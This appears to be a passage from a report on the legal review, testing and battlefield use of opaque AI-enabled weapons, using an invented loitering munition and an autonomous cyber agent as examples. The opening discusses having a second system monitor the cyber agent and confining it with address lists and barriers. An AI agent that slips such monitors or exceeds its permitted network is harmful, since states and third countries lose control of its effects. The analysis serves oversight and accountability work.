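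Margulies proposes four precautions for states that use such agents. They should map an adversary's networks before a crisis, because there will be no time during one, and have at least one other system monitor the main agent. After an operation, they should help repair the damage, including damage to third countries, and they should regularly review the agents' performance. Lawyers will have to decide whether these precautions are enough to approve a tool whose steps nobody can list. Orders can also bar the tool from certain networks.

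The watching system is the most useful of the four for the estimate, because it could serve as a run-time monitor like the munition's. If it had a list of permitted addresses and a barrier that the agent can't cross, the planners of the hypothetical operation could say that their agent will touch only the radar's network, whatever it does there. They would still have to find out whether the radar and the hospital share a generator.

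## Legal review and approval, and reviewing again after changes

Testers and planners then pass their evidence to a legal reviewer, who must judge whether the armed forces may use the weapon and under what limits. For the invented loitering munition, the reviewer has a record of 299 clean encounters in a dry desert, a note that nobody has tried the software on wet ground, and no access to the recognition model. In the United States, senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons. The legal review and the officials' approval both apply to one version of the software, which the supplier may replace a month later.

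### The questions in a weapons review

The duty to review comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. When states that have joined the protocol study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare, they must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined, but its armed services review their weapons under national policy.

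The treaty doesn't specify how to conduct a review. Alec Tattersall, an Australian air force officer, and Damian Copeland, a specialist in weapons law, propose a procedure for autonomous cyber weapons in a chapter of the book edited by Liivoja and Väljataga. Most of the procedure would also suit the munition. In 2021 they counted 14 states that publicly acknowledged carrying out legal reviews of weapons, and only a few had said that these reviews covered cyber weapons.

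The reviewer first describes how the weapon works and performs, and then its "normal or expected use". The wording of the expected use determines which conditions the approval covers. "Attacks on armoured vehicles in open country" includes wet farmland, while "attacks on armoured vehicles in dry desert" does not. If the reviewer accepts the first description, the approval will cover terrain where nobody has measured the weapon's performance.

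The reviewer then asks whether any treaty bans this type of weapon, whether it causes combatants unnecessary suffering, whether its users can direct it at a particular military target and limit its effects, and whether it would do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. The reviewer may also consider domestic law and the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that protects people through "principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers the case. States disagree about whether the clause adds any binding rule.

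A reviewer can answer the question about direction for a rifle by checking whether the bullet goes where the soldier points it. The rest depends on the soldier, and the reviewer presumes that he will obey the law. Tattersall and Copeland call this an "instrument" review. They argue that the presumption fails once software does part of the soldier's job, so they add a "use" review to check whether the software can carry out the rules on attack in its expected use. For the invented munition, this means checking whether it can distinguish a tank from a tractor and whether it will break off its attack if the crew surrenders. They know of no algorithm that can weigh civilian harm against military advantage as a person does, although existing tools can estimate the harm. The munition's reviewer might avoid that problem by approving it only for areas without civilians.

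Another difficulty is that the legal standard is what a reasonable commander would do, while a programmer needs a number. Tattersall and Copeland give the example of 98–99% certainty that an object is a military objective, and they expect states to set such figures above the legal minimum. The reviewer then has to check how often the weapon is right when it reports that level of certainty. On wet farmland, the invented munition was right only 60% of the time when it reported 95% confidence, so a rule requiring 95% certainty would have let many of its mistakes through.

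Reliability figures for conventional munitions do not measure whether a weapon hits the right target. Tattersall and Copeland cite an American estimate that these munitions typically work 95% to 99% of the time, but by that measure a munition that hits a tractor by mistake counts as a success if it detonates correctly.

### Evidence that other people selected

Legal reviewers seldom run trials themselves. The developer decides which early results to hand over, the programme office decides which conditions are worth paying to test, and the testers decide what goes into the summary. These choices can leave the reviewer with a misleading file even if everyone involved is honest.

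Suppose a munition wrongly engages in 1% of its encounters with non-targets, and the supplier runs five separate trials of 100 such encounters each. Each trial has about a 37% chance of producing no wrong engagements, so the chance that at least one of the five produces none is about 90%. If the supplier submits only its best trial, the reviewer will probably see a perfect record. The reviewer should therefore ask for a list of every trial, including abandoned ones, before reading any results.

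A reviewer may be unable to examine the code because another state or a company owns it, or because it runs to millions of lines. Tattersall and Copeland suggest that the reviewer could then rely on the weapon's measured effects and demand greater statistical confidence, or ask the developer to check the code and give assurances. If the code is available but too long to read, software tools could check it. Greater statistical confidence makes it less likely that good test results were luck, but it doesn't reveal that the munition relies on mud. A developer that doesn't know about the mud either may sincerely assure the reviewer that the munition recognises tanks.

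Tattersall and Copeland think reviewers should concentrate on whether they can predict a weapon's effects, and less on how the code produces them. They think the law of war does not require software to be explainable, so reviewers can assess an opaque weapon. But a reviewer can predict its effects only if testers have measured them in similar conditions, or if somebody understands the software well enough to reason beyond the tests. Neither is true of the invented munition on wet farmland. Tattersall and Copeland accept that if a reviewer cannot properly analyse part of a weapon's expected use, the state will probably have to limit or prohibit that use.

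They also want lawyers to take part while engineers are still writing the specification. A lawyer who joins then can ask for trials on farmland, or for a contract that gives the reviewer the training data. The money for trials has usually been spent by the final review.

### Which parts of a cyber weapon to review

In the hypothetical attack on the radar, the reviewer can read the weapon's code but can't examine the target. States usually build such a weapon for one operation, which narrows the review. But the weapon may never send back data, so nearly all the evidence has to come from tests. Tattersall and Copeland recommend testing in stages, starting with the code itself and moving on to a copy of the target computer, a simulated network, a model with real machinery and finally a live network. If the weapon fails at one stage, it goes back to an earlier one.

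International law does not settle which parts of the weapon need review. A state could examine everything the weapon needs for its expected use, or only the parts that select and attack the target. The narrower choice would leave out the code that spreads the weapon from one computer to another. That would be a serious omission, because NotPetya did most of its damage abroad by spreading. Tattersall and Copeland also describe a risk-based approach, borrowed from aviation and the car industry, in which reviewers examine any part whose failure could cause significant harm. This approach would take more work but would cover the code that spreads the weapon.

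Reviewers of cyber weapons also have to consider questions that seldom arise with bombs. Stuxnet left code on thousands of computers that it did not damage, and states have yet to decide whether such leftover code counts as an effect of the attack. A weapon that travels through a neutral country's network may also raise questions under the law of neutrality.

An AI agent that picks its own method is even harder to review. Tattersall and Copeland believe a review is still possible as long as the reviewer knows the effects, even if nobody knows which method the software will use. For the agent attacking the radar, the reviewer would need to know that none of the methods it might use would cut off the hospital's power.

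### Approval, limits or refusal

The reviewer can approve the weapon, approve it with conditions, or refuse approval. Unrestricted approval of the hypothetical munition would be hard to defend on the evidence of 299 desert encounters, but refusal would deprive the force of a weapon that may work well in the desert. The reviewer will therefore probably approve it with conditions. The same is likely for many opaque weapons, because the evidence is good in some places and absent in others.

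Conditions of approval may restrict where and how forces use the weapon, or require the developer to retrain or rewrite the software. They have to be specific enough for someone in the field to apply. If the condition is "suitable where agricultural vehicles are rare", a commander has to guess how rare. He can check "not within two kilometres of cultivated land, and not within three days of rain" against a map and a weather report, although the reviewer would need evidence for both figures. Staff officers can turn a condition that specific into orders for a particular operation.

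Tattersall and Copeland propose adding a section on future reviews to every decision. It would cover whether the weapon needs another review, what would trigger it, when it is due and who has authority to carry it out. This is one of their most useful proposals, because an approval without such a section can stay on file for years while the software changes.

### The Pentagon's senior review

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires three senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The Pentagon's research chief joins them for the first approval and its acquisition chief for the second.

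The directive requires realistic testing to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as anticipated against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its users intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. The directive makes the research chief responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. But it gives no figure for sufficient confidence, so one official might accept the 299 desert encounters while another might want 3,000.

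The technology must also be transparent to "relevant personnel", who must be able to audit and explain it. If these personnel include the testers, a supplier who keeps the training data secret would have trouble meeting the requirement. If they are only the supplier's engineers, the requirement does little to help anyone who has to judge the weapon.

The review matters more because American policy has put much of the human judgement into a weapon's design. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, found that the first version of the directive, from 2012, focused mainly on the design stage. American diplomats argued at the time that an operator who presses a button by reflex exercises little judgement, and that people can also exercise judgement through automation. That is a fair point about operators, but if people exercise their judgement mainly when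 they design and approve a weapon, opacity at those stages does more harm, since the operator may have little chance to make up for it.

Several kinds of weapon don't need the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode and supervised systems that defend a crewed base or ship against sudden or massed attacks by engaging objects such as missiles and drones. A gun that shoots down drones over a base might therefore be exempt. The invented munition would need the review because it hunts vehicles away from any base. The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons at all, so the legal review is the main formal check on the invented attack on the radar.

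A software change can also bring a weapon within the scope of the review. If a supplier adds an autonomous mode to a drone that previously needed an operator to choose each target, the drone needs senior approval even if the airframe and warhead have not changed.

### The 2026 rewrite and the Senate draft

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that called for an updated directive. The memorandum also told the Pentagon to adopt AI deliberately and in ways that respect the chain of command, AP reported. The Pentagon had 90 days, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. That period ended on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early November, so the 2023 text still seems to apply.

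The new definitions will matter as much as the new procedures, because they determine which weapons go to the senior officials. Just Security argued in July that the Pentagon should update its definitions rather than overhaul them, since people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

Congress may settle some of this itself. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence law that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed on 10 June. The draft would write the existing senior review into law and set criteria for testing. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and the Pentagon would have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. That record would help reviewers a good deal, because without it one brigade would not know that another had narrowly stopped a weapon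 from diving on a tractor.

The draft also calls for records of the data and "logic" behind each choice of target. A learned model's log can store the picture, the label and the confidence score, but these don't explain the choice. Unless the final law defines "logic", suppliers may meet the requirement with an automatically generated explanation that nobody has checked.

Liang thought the draft's passage through Congress was uncertain, and it had not become law by the summer. The House committee's version would give the Pentagon more discretion. Officials would have to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but with fewer specific requirements.

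The Senate draft relies on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon office that oversees realistic testing, to ensure that weapons work as anticipated. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Testing would continue, because the armed services do much of it themselves. But a reviewer who can't examine the software needs somebody independent of the programme to check how the trials were chosen, and the office would have fewer people to do that.

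### Ten days for a legal review

On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum intended to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons. According to the Pentagon's announcement, reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, legal reviews of these weapons should generally take 10 days once the necessary information has been received. The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

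Officials must also treat delay as a risk. According to ExecutiveGov, they have to use test results and approvals from other services, and issue interim approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The memorandum doesn't change the rules on when troops may shoot at a drone.

There is a strong case for fast reviews. Unknown drones have been flying over American bases, and people there remain exposed to them while a useful defence waits for approval. A review that takes a year may also approve software that the supplier has already replaced. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon created the command partly because its buying system wasn't keeping up with technology. In the longer term, American planners expect machines to outpace human decisions. NDTV's *Pentagon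 Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes an April 2026 targeting doctrine, which says that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told NDTV that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions.

Whether to hurry depends on how much harm more testing would prevent and how much harm the delay would allow. Suppose drones attack a base twice a month and a new gun would stop half of the attacks. If testing took three more months, the base would suffer three attacks that the gun would have stopped. If that testing had a 10% chance of revealing a fault that would otherwise cause five wrong engagements, it would prevent half a wrong engagement on average. Unless a wrong engagement is much worse than a successful drone attack, the base should have the gun now.

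The calculation can come out differently for the loitering munition. Suppose there is again a 10% chance of a hidden fault, which this time makes the munition attack 5% of the non-targets it meets. If the fault is present, about 16 of twenty one-hour flights over farmland with 30 non-targets an hour and no tanks would end in a wrong attack. Given the 10% chance of the fault, the expected number is 1.6. The force may also have other ways to destroy tanks while it waits. With opaque software, however, the 10% is a guess, and people who want the weapon soon will tend to guess low.

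Ten days is enough for a lawyer to read a complete file but not to fill a gap in it, since repeating the desert trial at twenty fresh encounters a day would take 15 days. The ten days don't start until the reviewer has the "necessary information", and that phrase is the reviewer's main protection. If reviewers insist that it includes results for every kind of ground where the weapon is expected to be used, the deadline will do little harm. But if officials treat a supplier's summary as enough, reviewers will approve weapons on evidence they had no time to question.

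Reusing earlier results carries a similar risk. Even if the gun and its software are identical, results from a desert base in Arizona may be good evidence for another desert base but poor evidence for a base beside a civilian airport. The rule on safety reviews accounts for this by referring to the same use, but it only works if someone notices that the use is different.

Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memorandum dated 5 November. Vincent (2026) explains in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that completed legal reviews will now reach the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser of the task force that leads the counter-drone effort. This changes only the route of finished reviews, but it sends them through an organisation whose main job is to get the weapons into use.

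### The GAO's survey of ten projects

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey in October 2026 on weapons and tools that use AI. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, the GAO questioned 10 officials about 10 of more than 300 such projects. Most of the 10 had taken at least first steps to follow the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI, which are not binding.

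Six of the officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. That is not necessarily bad, since a team that has found no risks may not have looked. It is more worrying that four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after fielding. Without monitoring, a reviewer may never learn that a weapon has started to behave differently.

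In 2023, the office that helps teach the principles had permission to hire ten people, but as of February 2026 only three of the posts were filled. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the shortage and define more clearly what its oversight body for AI must do. The Pentagon agreed but had not made the changes by 22 October. In January, Hegseth had said that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment".

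The survey shows that these gaps exist, but ten projects are too few to estimate how common they are across the department. Even if the GAO had picked the projects at random, three "don't know" answers out of ten would be consistent with a rate of about 7% to 65% across all projects. Some of the projects were also at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know the plans for monitoring. The answers came from people who worked on the projects, and not all of the ten were weapons.

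### Anthropic, the Pentagon and the right to judge

In early 2026 a supplier and the Pentagon disagreed publicly about who should decide whether a model is fit for autonomous weapons. Hegseth had ordered suppliers in January to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. AP reports that Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude. Hegseth tried to label the company a supply chain risk, a measure meant to guard against sabotage by foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued.

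There are good arguments for letting the supplier set limits. The developer knows best how it trained the model and where the model fails, and much of that knowledge never reaches a legal reviewer. A company may also reasonably refuse to let a customer use a general-purpose product for a task it wasn't built for, particularly if a mistake could kill someone.

There are also good arguments for the Pentagon's position. The state answers for its weapons under international law, and its officials can see secret tests and intelligence that the supplier can't. If each company could forbid certain uses, commanders might face different prohibitions on different parts of one system. Elected governments are also accountable to the public for military policy in a way that companies are not.

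A contract term allowing "any lawful use" of a model assumes that someone has already established what the model can do, because whether an attack is lawful depends partly on whether the weapon can tell a soldier from a civilian. A supplier's refusal to allow a use doesn't show that the model would fail in a weapon with other sensors and safeguards that the supplier may never have tested. A contract could require the supplier to disclose known failures and changes to the model, and leave the state to test the complete weapon and decide whether to approve it. That would give the reviewer better evidence, but it would not satisfy a company that objects to fully autonomous weapons on principle, or one that thinks no available test is good enough.

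### When an update makes old evidence invalid

When a supplier retrains the munition's recognition model, the count of clean encounters restarts at zero, but the rules require another review only if the change is large enough. Tattersall and Copeland set the threshold at a substantive modification. The U.S. Department of Defense requires a new senior review if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that they fall outside the earlier approval. The counter-drone memorandum refers to a material change that creates a new risk. These criteria work well enough for a new warhead, because an engineer can calculate what it will do. With a learned model, the size of a change in the data or code is a poor guide to the change in behaviour, so officials may have to test the new version to find out whether it needs another review.

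Tattersall and Copeland ask whether a "small change" should mean a small change to the software's structure or to its results. For learned models, results are the better measure. Two versions of a model may have very different parameters but give the same answers, and a slight adjustment to the parameters may change how the model labels the objects that matter most. Software that keeps learning while in service would need almost continuous review.

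A full retest repeats the original trials on the new version. It gives the best evidence, but 299 encounters take 15 days, so if a supplier sent an update every month, retesting would keep the range busy half the time. A regression test takes less time. Testers run the new version on a fixed set of old cases and check that it hasn't become worse.

Reviewers should compare the old and new versions' answers one by one, because an overall score can hide new faults. Suppose the old version labels 9,500 of 10,000 stored pictures correctly, and the new one corrects 300 of the mistakes but makes 200 new ones. The score rises from 95% to 96%, but the new version gets 200 pictures wrong that the old one got right. If most of those show tractors in wet fields, the change has made the munition more dangerous to farmers.

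Regression tests are good at detecting the return of a known fault. If a munition relies on mud to identify targets, it might attack 80% of muddy tractors, so a test with five separate muddy tractors would miss the fault only about once in 3,000 tries. The same test would provide almost no evidence about a new fault that nobody suspects.

The force can also restrict the new version until testers have finished, for example by flying the munition only where that version has already passed, or by requiring an operator to confirm each target. It could instead keep the old version, but that is not always safer. If an enemy has learned to attract the munition with a painted shape, he can keep using the trick while the old software is in service. A quick update with strict limits may then be better than either a long retest or no update.

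| Change | Earlier evidence that still holds | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| New layout for the operator's screen | How the munition recognises targets | Regression test and a short trial with operators |
| Recognition model retrained | Proofs about unchanged flight limits | New recognition trials, with limits until they finish |
| Same model compressed for a smaller chip | Little, until testers compare the two versions | Comparison on stored pictures, then some flights |
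| Same software, but the enemy starts using decoys | Performance against ordinary vehicles | Trials with decoys, with limits until they finish |

The last row shows that evidence can go out of date even when the software hasn't changed. The directive therefore requires officials to monitor both the weapon and its surroundings for changes that call for more testing. If three in ten project officials don't know whether anyone will monitor their system, some of those changes could go unnoticed.

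Reviewers also need to know exactly what has changed. A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September may help. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, teams that use AI to write software must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test it. A person must also approve any change AI makes to code that affects safety or security. Reviewers can use these records to decide which trials to repeat, but not to predict the results.

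An approval should therefore name the software version it covers, and the force must be able to check which version each weapon carries. If a brigade receives 40 of the invented munitions, all identical from the outside, and 25 have the reviewed software while 15 have a retrained model, the approval covers only the 25.

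## The commander's decision to rely on the weapon in an operation

A brigade commander who receives the hypothetical munition may use it within the limits stated in its approval, but he still has to decide whether to use it on a particular day over particular ground. The test report gives him an average from many encounters in a place the testers chose, and he has to estimate from that average how the munition will perform in one operation.

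Suppose a commander has 25 munitions with the reviewed software and must decide whether to rely on them against enemy armoured vehicles that he expects to cross a stretch of desert. A few days later, he faces the same choice about armoured vehicles in a town.

### Comparing the operation with the tested conditions

His staff take each condition in the test report and compare it with what they know about the operation:

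| | Desert trial | Desert operation | Town operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | Dry sand | Dry sand and gravel | Asphalt, walls, gardens, puddles |
| Objects it must not attack | Trucks, cars, water tanks | Trucks, cars, a few tractors | Buses, ambulances, diggers, delivery vans |
| Enemy action | None | Perhaps smoke | Decoys, vehicles parked against houses |
| Clean encounters in such conditions | 299 | 299, if the differences don't matter | 0 |

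No operation matches a trial exactly. If anyone knew which features the munition responds to, the staff could ignore most of the differences. Nobody does, so the staff have to ask the testers whether they varied each condition and what happened when they did. Tractors are a greater concern than gravel here, because the testers never flew the munition near farm machinery. Requiring an exact match would rule out every operation, so the commander has to judge which gaps in the testing he can accept.

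### Counting the encounters

The staff then estimate how many non-targets the munition will encounter. Footage from a reconnaissance drone shows about 30 civilian vehicles an hour on the desert track, so a munition that circles for twenty minutes will encounter about ten. The desert trial supported an upper limit of 1% wrong engagements per encounter. If the commander accepts that the operation matches the trial, he should expect at most 0.1 wrong engagements per operation, or one in every ten operations.

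Over 1,000 encounters with non-targets, the same weapon has a hundred times as many chances to go wrong, and the commander should expect up to 10 mistaken attacks. This assumes that he keeps sending replacements, since each munition destroys itself in its first attack. If he sends only his 25 munitions, and each would meet 40 non-targets, the figure is about 8.

| Non-target encounters | Expected wrong engagements at 1% | Chance of at least one at 1% | Chance of at least one if every rate seemed equally likely before the trial |
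|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 10% | 3% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 10 | almost 100% | 77% |

The figures at 1% are upper limits, and the last column gives a less pessimistic estimate from the same 299 encounters. The commander might accept either figure for the short desert operation. But over 1,000 encounters, even the less pessimistic estimate gives a 77% chance of at least one wrong engagement.

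The staff must count encounters the way the testers did. If the testers counted every pass over a vehicle, and the munition will pass over each of the ten civilian vehicles six times, the operation has 60 encounters and the ceiling is 0.6. The share of attacks made on the wrong objects also depends on the number of real targets. If there are only ten armoured vehicles among the 1,000 other objects, and the munitions attack nine of the ten, more than half of all attacks could be on the wrong objects.

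### From the desert to the town

When the enemy moves into the town, the staff cannot estimate the risk by applying the 1% limit to a larger number of encounters, because that limit came from tests with trucks, cars and water tanks on dry sand. The town has buses, diggers on tracks and vans half hidden behind walls, and the munition was never tested against any of them. The testers calculated the limit by setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05, where p is the rate of wrong engagements and n is the number of clean encounters. For the town n is zero, and (1 − p)^0 equals 1 for any p. The tests are therefore consistent with any rate in the town from 0% to 100%.

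The commander may reasonably doubt that the munition would attack every bus. However, his doubt rests on the assumption that the software recognises vehicles roughly as he does, and no test supports that.

Even a brief flight over the town can account for most of the upper limit on expected wrong engagements. Suppose an operation involves 100 encounters, 90 in the desert and 10 at the edge of the town. The desert encounters contribute at most 0.9 expected wrong engagements. The tests can't rule out a wrong engagement in every one of the other ten, so the upper limit for the whole operation is 10.9, compared with 1 if all 100 encounters were in the desert.

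The commander could ask for more evidence. For example, a munition with its dive disabled could fly over the town for two hours and record what it would have attacked. If it met 300 different vehicles and would have attacked none, the 1% limit would hold there too, at least in that weather and for the part of the flight before the dive. But a munition that circled for an hour would meet 150 vehicles at that rate, and could still have a 78% chance of attacking one of them. The extra flights would have measured a risk that was previously unknown, but that risk is probably too high to accept.

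### Military gain, alternatives and the law

The law of armed conflict sets no numerical threshold for this decision. The U.S. Army lawyer Matthew Miller summarises the main duties in *Command Responsibility* (2021). Forces may direct attacks only at military targets, and must do everything feasible to verify that a target is one. They must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage". If several weapons would achieve the same advantage lawfully, forces must choose the one with the least risk to civilians.

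The rule against excessive harm covers civilians harmed incidentally, for example because they are near a real target. If the munition selects a tractor, a large military gain elsewhere does not make the tractor a lawful target. But soldiers also make mistakes about targets, so the commander has to decide how much risk of error is acceptable once he has taken every feasible precaution.

Suppose the armoured vehicles in the desert will reach an outpost of 40 soldiers within the hour. Artillery could stop them as well as the munition could, but it would hit an expected 0.4 civilian vehicles. The expected number for the munition is at most 0.1, so the commander should prefer it to the artillery. It would probably be better still to have an operator confirm each target, if this could be done without letting the column escape.

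In the town, nobody can show that the munition is the least harmful choice, because nobody can put an upper limit on the harm it might do there. A team with anti-tank missiles would be a better choice if its members can see what they are shooting at, although the commander may also consider the danger to the team. He has time to ask for test flights if the vehicles are under repair and will stay for three days, but not if they are in a column an hour from his outpost. The urgency might justify accepting more uncertainty, but it doesn't make the munition more predictable.

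### The argument that commanders must understand the weapon

Some writers think that comparing test results with an operation is not enough, because a commander who can't understand a weapon can't make the judgements the law requires. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A commander must verify targets, foresee the likely harm to civilians and weigh it against the military gain.
2. To do this, he must be able to predict what the weapon will do in the place where he sends it.
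3. He can't make that prediction if nobody can explain how the weapon works.
4. If the weapon makes an unlawful attack, somebody must be able to find out why, so that the people responsible answer for it.
5. Nobody can find this out if the weapon's workings are opaque.

The advocacy group Article 36 links opacity to prediction and accountability. Its reasoning would imply that a commander can't lawfully rely on an opaque weapon, although the legal requirement it proposes would prohibit only certain forms of system. The group points out that some civil laws already require an explanation for people harmed by automated data processing. On the same principle, if a munition destroyed a farmer's tractor, the farmer could demand to know why it had attacked.

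Miller draws a more modest conclusion from the law. He proposes to define "meaningful human control", a phrase American diplomats had complained was ambiguous, as the control a commander needs to command responsibly. The commander must understand the weapon's capabilities and limitations and explain them to his forces. He must also be able to limit at least the time and area in which it operates, and to investigate effectively if it does something unexpected. The definition does not require direct control over every attack, because commanders don't control every shot their soldiers fire either.

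The weakest step in the argument is the claim that people can't predict what they can't explain. The desert trial supports a useful prediction of how the munition will perform in the desert, even though nobody can explain its recognition model. Article 36's point about "specific outcomes" is stronger, since a commander can't tell from a failure rate which tractor the munition will attack. But he may use artillery even though he can't predict exactly which shell will land short.

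The claim about investigation is also too strong. If the munition transmitted its last pictures before impact, testers could run the tractor's picture through the same software, then replace the mud with sand and see whether the label changed. They might find the cause this way without being able to explain every number in the model. Without those pictures, they would have much less evidence, and Miller's requirement would be hard to meet.

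### The argument for relying on a record and experience

Wood, a philosopher, argues that trust has never depended on transparency. People trust colleagues without being able to see into their minds, and soldiers work with dogs whose behaviour they can't fully explain. If an opaque system works as intended under a wide range of test conditions, its users have reason to call it capable and reliable.

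The handler of a combat assault dog learns when it is likely to misbehave, decides when to let it off the leash, and is responsible for what it does. Wood thinks soldiers should handle autonomous weapons in a similar way. They would be present while developers trained the system, learn about its data, and try to trick or break it. An army could not buy a finished system and expect a unit to use it well, just as a stranger could not buy a trained dog and expect it to obey.

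This demands much more than trusting a good test record. Wood also accepts that familiarity doesn't guarantee good predictions. Pet owners may trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, yet be worse at predicting their behaviour, so handlers need some technical knowledge too.

A record may also measure the wrong quality. Wood gives the example of a system that reliably finds and hits enemy vehicles but never takes account of nearby civilians. Similarly, the 299 desert encounters show how seldom the hypothetical munition attacked a truck, but not whether it would refrain from attacking a tank with a family standing beside it.

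*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) takes a more cautious view. It argues that, other things being equal, a commander should not deploy an opaque system. She should first consider using a deterministic system (one that always responds to the same input in the same way), delegating to human subordinates, or learning more about the opaque system.

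Wood and Rebera's main exception depends on treating judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and overload use up. In their example, a commander can manage the present threat but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front. If she has no better alternative, she might let an opaque system analyse reconnaissance data, or attack incoming missiles and drones by itself, to leave her more capacity for decisions that need a person. But she must at least minimally understand how the system works, what mistakes it might make and how serious they would be. Without that understanding, they say, she ought not to deploy it, and her superiors should take the choice away from anyone who lacks the judgement to make it.

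A commander has only so much judgement to use in a day, so she might sensibly delegate before she is exhausted. Wood and Rebera go too far in suggesting that, if she has delegated only what was necessary, she should finish the day with almost no judgement left. A commander who plans to finish the day exhausted has no reserve for a surprise, and tired people are often poor judges of how tired they are.

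Experience is also harder to gain with an expendable munition than with a dog. A handler may correct the same dog hundreds of times, but each munition attacks only once, and wrong engagements may be too rare for a platoon to see any. After the model has been retrained a few times, soldiers may be relying on experience with software that the brigade no longer uses. Wood's proposal that soldiers attend the training would help if they could attend again when the model changed, because they would see many more failures there.

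### Unfamiliar conditions and identical copies

In the town, the commander can learn almost nothing from the test record, and Wood himself says that nobody can be sure how a system will behave in a novel environment. Some understanding of the recognition model would help more. If the commander knew that the model relied on mud, he could foresee problems in a wet field, which the desert test flights had not covered. But even a complete explanation of the software would not show him where the enemy had placed decoys or how many ambulances were on the road.

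The two sides largely agree about the town. Neither Miller's model nor Wood and Rebera's gives the commander good grounds to launch there on the evidence he has. The two models differ more from Article 36 over a weapon that nobody can explain but that has a long record in matching conditions, such as a system that shoots down missiles over an empty sea. A strict requirement for an explanation might forbid its use there and leave a ship less well defended. The argument from the record is stronger in that case, as long as somebody checks that the conditions still match.

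The comparison with animals fails when a force has many copies of one weapon. Wood notes that networked AI systems can spread a mistake across many platforms, and that an AI's mistake is more often a sign of a wider fault than an animal's is. If each of 25 dogs has an independent 1% chance of attacking the wrong person, the chance that at least one will do so is about 22%. Suppose instead there is a 1% chance that the enemy has found a decoy that attracts all of a force's 25 munitions. The expected number of wrong attacks is 0.25 in both cases, but with the decoy all 25 would happen at once. A commander who has come to trust one munition has therefore learned little about how many could fail together.

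### Liability for war crimes

A commander who misjudges a weapon may also be prosecuted. According to Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, a commander who launches a weapon to kill protected civilians, or knows that it will do so in the ordinary course of events, can be convicted of committing the crime himself. This seldom applies to a commander who sends the munition over wet farmland hoping to find tanks. He has taken a risk, but recklessness alone does not meet the International Criminal Court's usual requirement of intent or knowledge.

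Buchan and Tsagourias therefore turn to command responsibility, which makes commanders criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Under the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, a commander is liable only if he had effective control over the subordinates, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures. The crimes must also have resulted from his failure to exercise proper control.

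Courts developed the doctrine of command responsibility for human subordinates, but Buchan and Tsagourias propose to treat an autonomous weapon as a subordinate because it also works within a system of command. This is hard to reconcile with Wood's view that machines execute processes and don't "act" in the legal or ethical sense. If he is right, it is difficult to see how a weapon could commit the crime that its commander failed to prevent. Wood instead holds the handler responsible for the decision to release the weapon, though he is not proposing a definition of a crime.

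The rule on what a commander "should have known" matters especially for opaque software. Tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda asked whether a commander had information that put him on notice, while the Rome Statute requires him to look for information. Suppose the munition's summary gives "less than 1% wrong engagements" but doesn't mention that the trial took place in a desert. Under the tribunals' test, a commander who used it on farmland might say that nothing had warned him. Under the Rome Statute, a prosecutor could reply that he should have asked where the munition was tested. Miller likewise thinks commanders can't rely unreasonably on assurances from superiors or subordinates.

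According to Buchan and Tsagourias, a commander must understand a weapon well enough to be confident that it will comply with the law and that he can intervene if necessary. He doesn't have to check every line of code or predict everything the weapon will do. A lack of technical expertise is no excuse, but he isn't liable if he assesses the available information reasonably and still reaches the wrong conclusion.

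Opacity could protect a commander, since the less anyone can know about a weapon, the less he "should have known". Buchan and Tsagourias partly address this problem by looking at the decision to launch. They say a reasonable commander would not deploy a weapon in an environment where he has no control over it, can't reliably predict how it will act or has not tested it. That would count against using the munition in the town. But command responsibility also requires effective control, so a weapon that acts outside its commander's control may fall outside the doctrine, even if launching it was unreasonable.

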